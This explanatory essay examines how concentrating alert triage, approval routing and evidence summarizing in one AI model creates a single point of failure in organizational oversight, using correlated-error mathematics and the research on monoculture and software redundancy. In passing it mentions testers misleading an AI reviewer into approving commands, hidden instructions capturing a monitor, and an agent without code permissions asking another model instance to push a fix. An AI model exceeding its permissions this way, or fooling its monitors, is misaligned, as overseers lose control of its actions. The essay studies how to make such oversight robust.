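# Single points of failure when one AI system mediates an organization's oversight

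## How an AI system comes to stand between an organization and its overseers

Oversight in an organization means checking what its people and software do, and stopping them where necessary. The overseers responsible for this include compliance officers, security teams and engineers who must approve a change before it goes live. They rarely see events firsthand. Nobody at a large bank reads every transaction, so clerks, fixed rules and dashboards have long selected what reaches the people in charge. In 2025 and 2026 a number of large companies handed much of that selection to AI models. Some of them were also using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks step by step with little supervision, and agents produce many more actions to check.

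A mediating system is the AI model or platform that stands between events and overseers. It can decide which alerts anyone sees (triage), who may approve a request (routing), and what evidence the approver reads (summarizing). An organization that gives all three jobs to one model may create a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the whole arrangement fail. The organization chart will not show this, and the documented process will still include an alert queue, an approval step and a human decision.

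### Triage

Security software raises more alerts than analysts can read, and many teams used to leave the weaker signals uninvestigated. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude now reads every security alert before an analyst does. According to Anthropic (2026), the tool gathers context from chat messages, internal documents, code and data stores. It then labels the alert a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behavior, and adds a confidence score so that analysts know where to look first. The share of alerts that turn out to be false positives has fallen from roughly one in three before the tool to 7 percent.

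That figure measures wasted effort but not misses, which are bad actions or real warnings that a monitor lets through. (A monitor is any AI model, fixed rule or person that checks an action or record and returns a verdict.) If Claude labeled a real intrusion harmless, the false-positive rate would look as good as before. Anthropic acknowledges this gap. The team tracks its disagreements with Claude, but is still working out how often Claude catches something that analysts would have missed, and how often analysts catch something that Claude would have missed.

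Payments pass through similar filters. According to AWS News' *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025), Amazon screens about 2 billion transactions a day in three tiers: a screening engine, a machine-learning filter and AI agents that investigate what remains. The system automates 60 percent of cases.

### Routing

Coding agents are the best-documented example. OpenAI's agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a bounded area of the computer where it may edit files and run commands freely. It must ask for approval before it does anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode in which a separate AI agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

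*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. A reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three went to a person. Under manual approval, all 720 would have gone to a person. The reviewing agent denied 90.3 percent of the overeager actions in a synthetic test set, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

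Routing can also shift authority from one group of people to another. At Anthropic, Claude reads the design of a new project and assesses its security risks. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* says that a team may approve its own project if Claude rates the launch risk as low enough. The security team therefore gives up its say over a project because of a model's rating, though people later review a sample of all automated approvals.

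How much of its review process a company automates can depend largely on which decisions it classes as "low risk," and it can change that classification. Meta said in 2025 that it was automating only low-risk decisions in its reviews of new products. NPR (2025) obtained internal documents in which the company was considering automated reviews for youth risk and AI safety as well.

### Summarizing

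The payments company Stripe must run deeper checks on some customers. Its analysts used to spend much of their time collecting records from scattered sources, a task AI agents now do. Phillippi and Cui (2026), in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*, report that the agents cut review handling time by 26 percent and received helpfulness ratings above 96 percent, while human experts kept the final decision. The agents run their analysis before the reviewer opens the case, according to a summary by the software company ZenML.

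A reviewer rating an agent's work for helpfulness can mark down a clumsy or irrelevant paragraph, but can hardly mark down the absence of a document that the agent never fetched. Such an omission does not change the legal position. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that where an AI system only analyzes and presents information, a human in theory makes the decision and the regulated company stays responsible for it. It also identifies a clear risk that these humans will at some point stop judging for themselves and rubber-stamp what the system suggests.

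### Why companies choose one system

The three jobs tend to overlap. FIS, a supplier of banking software, is building an agent with Anthropic that combines triage and summarizing for money-laundering investigations. According to A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*, the agent is meant to assemble the evidence from a bank's systems, compare it with known patterns of crime and bring the higher-risk cases to an investigator.

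The most obvious motive is cost. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, executives named cost savings as their top goal for AI-enhanced services in financial crime compliance, and case summaries cut the preparation for an investigation from 45 minutes to seconds. Reviewers' time is also limited. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review. Its remedies include triage by risk, so that automated policy handles low-risk actions, and summarizing tools for reviewers. This is sound advice, and following it leads an organization toward a system that mediates its oversight.

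The human check that such a system replaces may also have been weak. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while an AI classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the classifier, however, and users at work may well do better than the testers, who had no project of their own at stake. Still, engineers have wanted such a filter enough to build one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

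Meta's main arguments for using AI in risk review are consistency and scale. Its teams conduct tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, expects AI to apply the same standards across all of them. Using one model guarantees one policy, but it may not guarantee the same verdict each time. Anthropic accepts that Claude may investigate the same alert differently on different days, and counts this as an advantage because a later investigation sometimes finds what an earlier one missed.

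An AI system can also take on more oversight tasks because it already has the full context of each case. A failed login is hard to interpret until someone finds the chat message about planned maintenance. A system that has gathered such context for triage already has most of what it needs to choose an approver and write a summary, whereas a second system would need the same access and would repeat the work. Records from one task are also used in another. At OpenAI, an AI triage agent investigates alerts about Codex by reading Codex's logs, which include approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team (OpenAI, 2026). An AI agent may have made some of those approval decisions.

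### The path of one bad payment

In a hypothetical company, AI agents propose 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are bad: forged invoices, duplicate bills, and transfers to a fraudster's account. Checking every payment by hand, at two minutes each, would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The company instead uses one AI model to triage alerts, route approvals and write summaries.

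1. A fraudster sends a forged invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a new bank account number. A payment agent reads it and proposes to pay.
2. A fixed rule raises an alert, as it does for every account that the company has not paid before. Most such alerts are harmless.
3. The mediating model triages the alert. The supplier is familiar and the amount is normal, so the model marks the case as low risk.
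4. The same model routes the request. Low-risk cases go to a clerk who approves payments in batches, and the fraud team never receives this one.
5. The same model writes the clerk's summary: known supplier, usual amount, invoice attached. It leaves out the change of account number.
6. The clerk reads the summary and approves. The money leaves.

The company's records now show an alert, a risk rating, a correctly assigned approver and a human signature. But steps 3, 4 and 5 all rest on the same judgment, that a familiar name makes a payment safe, and the clerk in step 6 had nothing else to go on. A different source of evidence would have helped, meaning an independent record against which a monitor checks an action, such as an invoice or a supplier register. The register held the supplier's real account number, but nothing in the process led anyone to open it.

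A check that does not rely on the model's account can break such a chain. Clinton reports that at Anthropic, an AI agent that investigates faults but has no permission to change code asked another Claude instance over chat to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. The company in the example could likewise block every payment to an unregistered account until an employee phones the supplier.

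### Wrong, unavailable or controlled

A mediating system can fail by being wrong, by being unavailable or by being under someone's control. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts AI failures into four levels and puts both wrong predictions and broken infrastructure in the level for technical components. For oversight it is better to separate them, because people notice an outage quickly but can miss a wrong verdict, which looks just like a right one.

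The forged invoice is both an error and a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because of one shared cause. How much a company should worry depends on the error correlation between its monitors, which is how far two monitors tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 (no link) to 1 (always together). The effective number of monitors is how many independent monitors would give as much information as the linked ones in use. Five monitors that always err together have an effective number of one. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that engineers could not use the usual calculation for redundant parts, which multiplies their separate reliabilities.

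Buying a second model does not necessarily remove the single point of failure. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which Anthropic used for its security alerts, belong to one model family, a group of models that share a developer and much of their training or design. A company that runs several models under different names can still have a monoculture, which is reliance on one model or on models so alike that they share weaknesses.

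The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the mediating model is unavailable. If the check fails open, actions proceed unchecked, and in a day's outage all 20 bad payments can go out. If it fails closed, actions are blocked, and 9,980 legitimate payments wait. The obvious compromise is to hand the work back to people, and Anthropic's coding agent does return to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. One developer can handle those approvals, but the payments company would need to find its 42 clerks by the next morning.

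Capture, in which a party with its own interest controls what overseers see or can decide, is the hardest of these failures to see from inside. That party might be a manager who sets the risk thresholds, a supplier who changes the model, or an outsider who hides instructions in a document that the model will read. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain of developers, deployers and users in which no single actor has a complete picture of the system, so the others can easily miss a change that one of them makes. Average accuracy would not reveal capture either, because a manager who wanted one false invoice to pass could leave the model's verdicts on the other 9,999 payments unchanged.

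## Why linked failures defeat redundant checks

An organization can arrange its checks in a chain or redundantly, and linked failures have opposite effects on the two arrangements. In a chain, every stage must pass a case on, so one failure loses the case. In a redundant arrangement, several monitors examine the same case and any of them can stop it, so harm follows only when all of them miss the problem.

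A warning may have to pass through triage, routing and summarizing before an overseer can act on it. If each stage independently loses 10 percent of the warnings it receives, 72.9 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the overseer. If all three stages would lose the same 10 percent, 90 percent reach the overseer, because the first stage has already dropped every warning the later stages would lose.

For a pure chain, this is a sound argument for giving all three jobs to one model, but the payments company also relies on later steps to correct earlier mistakes. After triage marked the forged invoice as low risk, the routing step could still have sent it to the fraud team, and a summary that mentioned the new account number could still have alerted the clerk. The three steps therefore also serve as redundant checks. If each step independently misses 10 percent of bad payments, all three miss one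 in a thousand, so with 20 bad payments a day, one gets through every 50 days. If all three steps miss the same payments, two get through every day.

When either of two monitors can block a payment, a bad payment gets through only if both miss it, but a legitimate payment is held up if either makes a mistake. Suppose each monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 9,980 legitimate payments. Together they hold up about 199 a day if their mistakes are independent, and about 100 if their mistakes coincide. A company that makes its monitors more independent will therefore catch more fraud but also raise more false alarms.

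### The chance that both monitors miss

Let p be the share of bad payments that each of two monitors misses, and φ (phi) the error correlation between them. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each monitor's score then has an average of p and a variance, or spread, of p(1 − p). If the monitors were independent, both would miss with probability p². The correlation is the excess over p², divided by the variance:

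φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the chance of a joint miss:

P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If each monitor misses 10 percent of bad payments (p = 0.1), both miss 1 percent at φ = 0, 4.5 percent at φ = 0.39 and 10 percent at φ = 1. Of the company's 20 bad payments a day, 0.2, 0.9 and 2 would then get past both monitors. The second monitor adds nothing at φ = 1. At φ = 0.39 it still more than halves the losses, but it misses 45 percent of the bad payments that the first monitor missed, compared with 10 percent at φ = 0.

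The value 0.39 is only illustrative. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it as the average correlation between the errors of nine language models that judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Models that check payments may share more or fewer of their errors.

The company might respond by buying better monitors. If each misses only 1 percent of bad payments, two independent monitors would jointly miss one in 10,000, while two with φ = 0.39 would jointly miss about 40 in 10,000. That is an improvement on 4.5 percent, but it is 40 times what independence would give, up from four and a half times. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore understates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the monitors get better.

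### A floor that more monitors cannot lower

Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, for redundant equipment such as a pair of emergency cooling pumps. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines β as the probability that, if one component has failed, a common cause has made the others fail too. For monitors, this splits the miss rate p into two parts. A share β of the misses comes from a cause that defeats every monitor, and the rest belong to each monitor separately. The chance that all n monitors miss is then roughly

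βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Each monitor the company adds shrinks the second term, but the total cannot fall below βp because the first term does not depend on n. The table shows how many of the 20 daily bad payments get past every monitor when each misses 10 percent.

| Monitors | If independent | If β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.40 |

With β = 0.2, a fourth monitor stops about one more bad payment every hundred days. To get below 0.4 bad payments a day, the company has to remove the shared cause of the monitors' failures. For example, all the monitors might read the invoice without opening the supplier register.

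A β of 0.2 is not pessimistic for hardware, since Littlewood cites data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. In his example, a system with three components works as long as two of them do, and it must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 18 demands in 1,000 if failures were independent, but on no more than about five once engineers allow for common causes.

Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve, though he found little hard evidence either way. Testing may remove the faults peculiar to one component and leave the shared ones, in which case β rises as p falls. If the same happens with monitors, a company could buy a more accurate model that lowers its measured miss rate but barely changes how often its monitors fail together.

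### Averages and majority votes

Instead of letting any one monitor block a payment, a company can average their scores or take a vote. Correlation limits the benefit here as well. Suppose the error of each of n monitors has variance σ², and every pair has the correlation φ. The variance of their average is

σ²(φ + (1 − φ)/n)

As n grows, the second part disappears and the variance settles at φσ², which no number of further monitors can reduce. An average of m independent monitors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of monitors:

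m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

At φ = 0.39, two monitors are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, five to 2.0 and nine to 2.2. Adding more monitors can never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli borrows the formula for these figures from survey statistics, where it corrects for neighbors' tendency to give similar answers.

The formula treats every pair of monitors as equally linked, and it applies to averages, not to joint miss rates. The joint miss rate of the two monitors is 4.5 percent, but using the effective number as an exponent, 0.1 to the power of 1.44, gives 3.6 percent.

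The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If independent monitors are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2 percent of the time, and a majority of five is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if the monitors are copies of one model and always agree, their majority is right only 90 percent of the time, however many there are. Their unanimous vote gives an overseer no more information than a single verdict, though it may look far more convincing.

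### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the late 1970s, long before anyone built panels of AI models, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and the system takes the majority's output. Software engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. They used two-program versions in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Some advocates expected that the individual programs could then be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

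*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

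Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities shared failures too. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those cases. Another Virginia program failed together with the same Irvine program 325 times, compared with about two times if their failures had been independent. The correlation between the errors of this second pair is only 0.22, but because the programs fail so rarely, it accounts for nearly all their joint failures.

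About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs, and some of these came from ordinary misconceptions. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them debug. Even the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

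### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the problem too small, and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. They also said that UCLA's experiments had used stricter methods and produced different results.

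Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 cases were used only to screen entries. The finished programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent in one UCLA study, although Knight and Leveson grant that the UCLA cases may have been harder. The newest UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

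Their best argument is that versions can fail together even if, as the UCLA teams reported, identical faults are rare. A voter compares outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. None of the UCLA studies tested statistically whether failures were independent, so none could contradict the finding.

Knight and Leveson also point to a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The confirmation was not entirely separate, since Knight co-wrote the study, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics. In their reply, Knight and Leveson concede that uncertainty about whether small student programs resemble industrial ones limits all the university experiments, including theirs.

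Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy was useless. Across all the groups of three that could be formed from their 27 programs, majority voting was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress this finding in *Modelling software design diversity*, and people who cite the experiment against diversity tend to leave it out. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates of seven in 10,000 cases for one program and four in 100,000 for three. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate for three would have been about one in a million. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

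### Why separate work does not give separate failures

A year before Knight and Leveson's journal paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how programs can fail together even if their writers never exchange a word. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. For that one input, two programs picked at random fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all the inputs that users will supply:

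E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is what the result would be if failures were independent. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So neither a low failure rate nor having the teams work separately is evidence that failures are independent.

In the payments company, θ is the chance that a monitor randomly chosen from those on the market misses a particular bad payment. Suppose 16 of the 20 bad payments are crude, and monitors miss each of them 0.5 percent of the time. The other four are like the forged invoice, with a familiar supplier and a normal amount, and monitors miss each of them 48 percent of the time. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, as before, but 4.6 percent of bad payments, or 0.92 a day, now get past both of two monitors, which corresponds to a φ of 0.40. The monitors'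 failures are correlated because both are more likely to miss the same four payments, which can happen even if they share no developer or training data.

Littlewood describes the same effect in equipment. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail than it first seemed. Similarly, if a company discovers that one monitor missed a problem with a payment, the problem is probably hard to detect, and the company should place less trust in the other monitor's approval of that payment.

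Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra programs are needed when failures are linked. They had no field data, so they assumed a distribution of difficulty in which no program fails on most inputs and up to a tenth of programs fail on a few. A single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed under their assumptions.

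Voting does even worse if there are inputs on which more than half of all programs fail. Each voter is wrong more often than right on those inputs, so the effect in Condorcet's theorem is reversed and a larger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. As the panel grows, its overall failure rate approaches the share of such inputs instead of zero. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs did best and adding more made the system less reliable. If monitors missed the four hard payments 60 percent of the time instead of 48, each monitor the company added to a voting panel would, on average, make the panel more likely to miss those payments.

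### Doing better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population, with one pattern of hard and easy inputs. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They supposed that an organization deliberately has its programs written by different methods, A and B, and that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that a program of each kind fails on the same input is then

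E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods struggle with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. The pair then fails together less often than two independent programs would.

Suppose the payments company keeps one monitor that reads invoices and adds another that checks only bank accounts and payment histories. Each still misses 10 percent of bad payments, with four hard cases and 16 easy ones, but the four that are hard for one are easy for the other. Both miss the same payment about once every 51 days. Two independent monitors would both miss the same payment every five days, and two with the same four hard cases would do so nearly every day. The correlation between the two monitors' misses is about −0.1, slightly below the range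 from 0 to 1 that is usual for similar monitors.

Littlewood warns that such negatively correlated failures "may be very rare" in practice. More usefully, if a company has no reason to prefer two monitors of type A to two of type B, one of each will on average do at least as well as either matched pair, even when the covariance is positive. In Littlewood's small invented data set, a mixed pair fails on 6.6 percent of demands and the matched pairs fail on 7.6 and 9.1 percent, while independent failures would give 2.9 percent. But if the company knows that type A is much better, two of type A may beat a mixed pair.

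The variance and covariance terms are hard to estimate because they depend on failures across a whole population of possible programs, and a software project can rarely afford to write more than two or three. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software requires, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The payments company can test independence more easily because its monitors miss often enough to count. Over 30 days, it should see about six joint misses if its two monitors are independent and about 27 if φ is 0.39, provided that it eventually finds out which payments were bad.

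## The arguments about monoculture

The payments company can count how often its own monitors miss the same payments. Most of the debate about monoculture, however, concerns many organizations relying on the same system. The main arguments come from three texts, one about attacks, one about the quality of decisions and one about the people those decisions affect. Only some of the steps in these arguments hold when a single organization uses one model at several stages of its oversight.

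### One attack on many machines

Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists, warned that this left most of the world's computers open to the same worms at the same time. It describes two ways an attack can threaten a whole society. The attack can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or it can set off a cascade, spreading from one machine to the next. The Slammer worm spread in a cascade. This took very little guesswork about each new machine because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities, and many owners had not installed a repair that was already six months old.

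Backup machines are a cheap and proven protection against random faults, but they do little against a cascade, because an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted organizations to run different kinds of software, as farmers grow more than one crop. They proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

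An analyst named Gartenberg replied, in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that virus writers target any popular system and that "Monoculture has nothing to do with it". That may explain which system attackers choose, but a single worm still does less damage if half the machines run something else. Microsoft later announced that Windows Vista would introduce a little diversity by scrambling some of its code to make worms less effective, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

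Inside one organization, an attack does not need to spread. The triage, routing and summarizing steps all read the same invoice, so one hidden instruction that works on the model can reach all three. The 50 percent cap is less useful here. If the company split its payments evenly between two models, an attack on either model would expose fewer payments, but the same model would still handle all three steps for each payment. The company would have to divide the steps between the models instead.

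A mediating system better fits the other kind of target that Geer and colleagues describe, the unique and valuable one. Their argument about such targets favors having only one system, because defenders can identify it and concentrate their effort on it. They write that advanced societies had largely managed to protect such targets, but that this takes enough trained people, which is "a tall order".

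### A better algorithm and worse hires

Geer and colleagues worried about rare disasters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a system can do harm even under ordinary conditions, and even if the system is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the second firm to hire takes the highest-ranked candidate left.

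Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. One of the ranking models in the paper, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

P(ranking) is proportional to a^(−d)

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a is the accuracy. If a is 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm, a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.2 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the people hired.

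| Rankings used | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| The shared algorithm | 7.39 | 5.00 | 12.39 |
| Two independent rankings as accurate as the algorithm | 7.39 | 5.28 | 12.67 |

The algorithm improves the first hire but worsens the second by slightly more. If it has wrongly put the best candidate last, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas a firm with its own ranking judges the remaining candidates independently. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm can expect 6.19 by doing the same and 6.14 by relying on its own ranking. If its rival does not, the figures are 6.41 and 6.21. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each can expect 6.19 instead of the 6.21 it would get if both relied on their own rankings.

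The loss in this example is only 0.2 percent. In another, with a different kind of ranking error, Kleinberg and Raghavan find a loss of about 4 percent. They prove that under two conditions, which the Mallows model always meets, a harmful algorithm of this kind exists however accurate the firms are on their own. But a shared algorithm that is much more accurate than the firms can still leave both better off. Under another standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by copying the first firm's ranking than by making an equally accurate one of its own.

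When one organization makes both decisions, there is no competition between firms. The organization bears the gains and losses from both, so it can choose the arrangement with the better overall result, though separate departments that each pick the most accurate tool could recreate the problem. A fresh look still has value, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a hiring committee with two posts to fill. The committee can appoint its top two candidates at once, or appoint one and meet the next day to rank the rest again. Under the first of their two conditions, the committee should meet again.

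A fraud team with time for two investigations has a similar choice. Suppose three suspicious payments would cost the company $10,000, $5,000 and nothing. Investigating the top two from one list with the algorithm's accuracy saves about $12,390 on average, while investigating one from each of two independent lists with that accuracy saves about $12,670. This assumes the second list is independent, but a second run of the same model on the same invoices may not be.

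### The same people failed everywhere

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, ask what happens if the other employers use the same or similar software. They say a person suffers a systemic failure if every decision-maker fails them, and they measure how far this exceeds chance:

H = P(every system fails the same person) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

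The ratio is 1 when systems fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of bad payments, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. About 4.5 percent of bad payments then get past both monitors, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent, so the ratio is 4.5. The ratio can be high even if every system is very accurate.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make models more likely to get the same people wrong. They trained groups of simple models on census and credit records. The models in a group either all learned from the same records or each learned from a separate sample of the same source. Error rates were almost identical in the two setups, but sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups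 could miss it.

Their tests of foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. For text, models that kept more of the shared foundation model intact generally shared more failures. For photographs, models trained from scratch on one collection failed the same people more often than models built on a common foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept the models built on it from learning the collection's quirks.

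Later evidence from real employers comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines screening models from the vendor pymetrics. Of these models, 42 served more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten. Some of this is automatic, because an applicant rejected by one company is also rejected by any other that uses the same model. But some applicants were rejected everywhere even when different pymetrics models assessed them.

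In the payments company, the ratio depends on what counts as a decision-maker. If the company treats its mediating model as a single check, the ratio is always 1 and shows nothing unusual. If the company counts triage, routing and summarizing separately, and each misses the same 10 percent of bad payments, the ratio is 100. Shared errors may hurt an honest supplier whose complaint about a blocked payment goes back to the model that blocked it, and may help a fraudster, who can send the same kind of invoice again once it has worked.

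### Running one model several times

Each stage is a new run of the model, but a new run may not correct an earlier error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by a learning procedure's internal randomness from errors caused by its data. Repeating the procedure on the same data can correct only the first kind. If a rare group is missing from the training records, every model that learns from them may fail the same member of that group, and only more data will help.

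Cohen and colleagues study the training of several models rather than repeated use of a finished one, but the distinction is useful here too. Running the mediating model three times is a partial check if it flags a changed account number on only some runs. If it has never learned that a new account for a familiar supplier is suspicious, all three runs will miss the forged invoice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the monoculture argument to a single software team that has one model write code, guard it and test it. If the model is prone to missing a certain kind of flaw, it can introduce one while writing the code and then miss it while guarding and testing. This is an inference from shared training, not a measurement of how often it happens. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) says that in such a case "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration", meaning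 the people in charge would see that several agents had checked the work and none had raised a concern.

The risk applies only to the parts of a process that depend on the model's judgment. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design for managing investments in which 21 agents run on one language model, which could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". But the agents calculate their portfolios with different fixed formulas, so the risk is mainly in the layer where language models judge the results. Similarly, the payments company's fixed rule flagged the forged invoice, and the loss occurred because the model had the power to dismiss the alert.

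### The case for one system

One good monitor can catch more bad payments than two mediocre ones. Suppose the company can afford either a thoroughly tested model that misses 2 percent of bad payments or two cheaper models that each miss 10 percent. Together, the two cheaper models miss fewer than the tested model only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.11. At a correlation of 0.39, they miss 4.5 percent. A second monitor also adds false alarms. A single system is easier to secure because the company has only one set of permissions to restrict and one model to test for hidden instructions.

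*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the fullest defense of monoculture. Raghavan had earlier co-written the 2021 paper on its dangers. Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics should not compare a single algorithm with a hypothetical group of independent judges, because human recruiters also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with foreign accents. They also argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove with a single algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from its ranking, whereas with many algorithms they also depend on how the algorithms interact and which firm hires first.

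A single system can also treat like cases alike. If the company assigned each invoice to one of several models at random, two identical suppliers could receive different verdicts. But the company can avoid this without relying on one model if it sends every payment through the same two monitors.

Hedden and Raghavan reply to the argument about exclusion that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use. Using more algorithms changes who those ten are. This is a good reply for hiring, but a company that catches one bad payment does not have to let another through. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where places are not limited in this way, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

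They also argue that competition limits the damage. A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, and in one theoretical model this freedom keeps total welfare to at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies. Nobody competes with a company's mediating AI in this way, and fraudsters have the strongest incentive to find what it overlooks.

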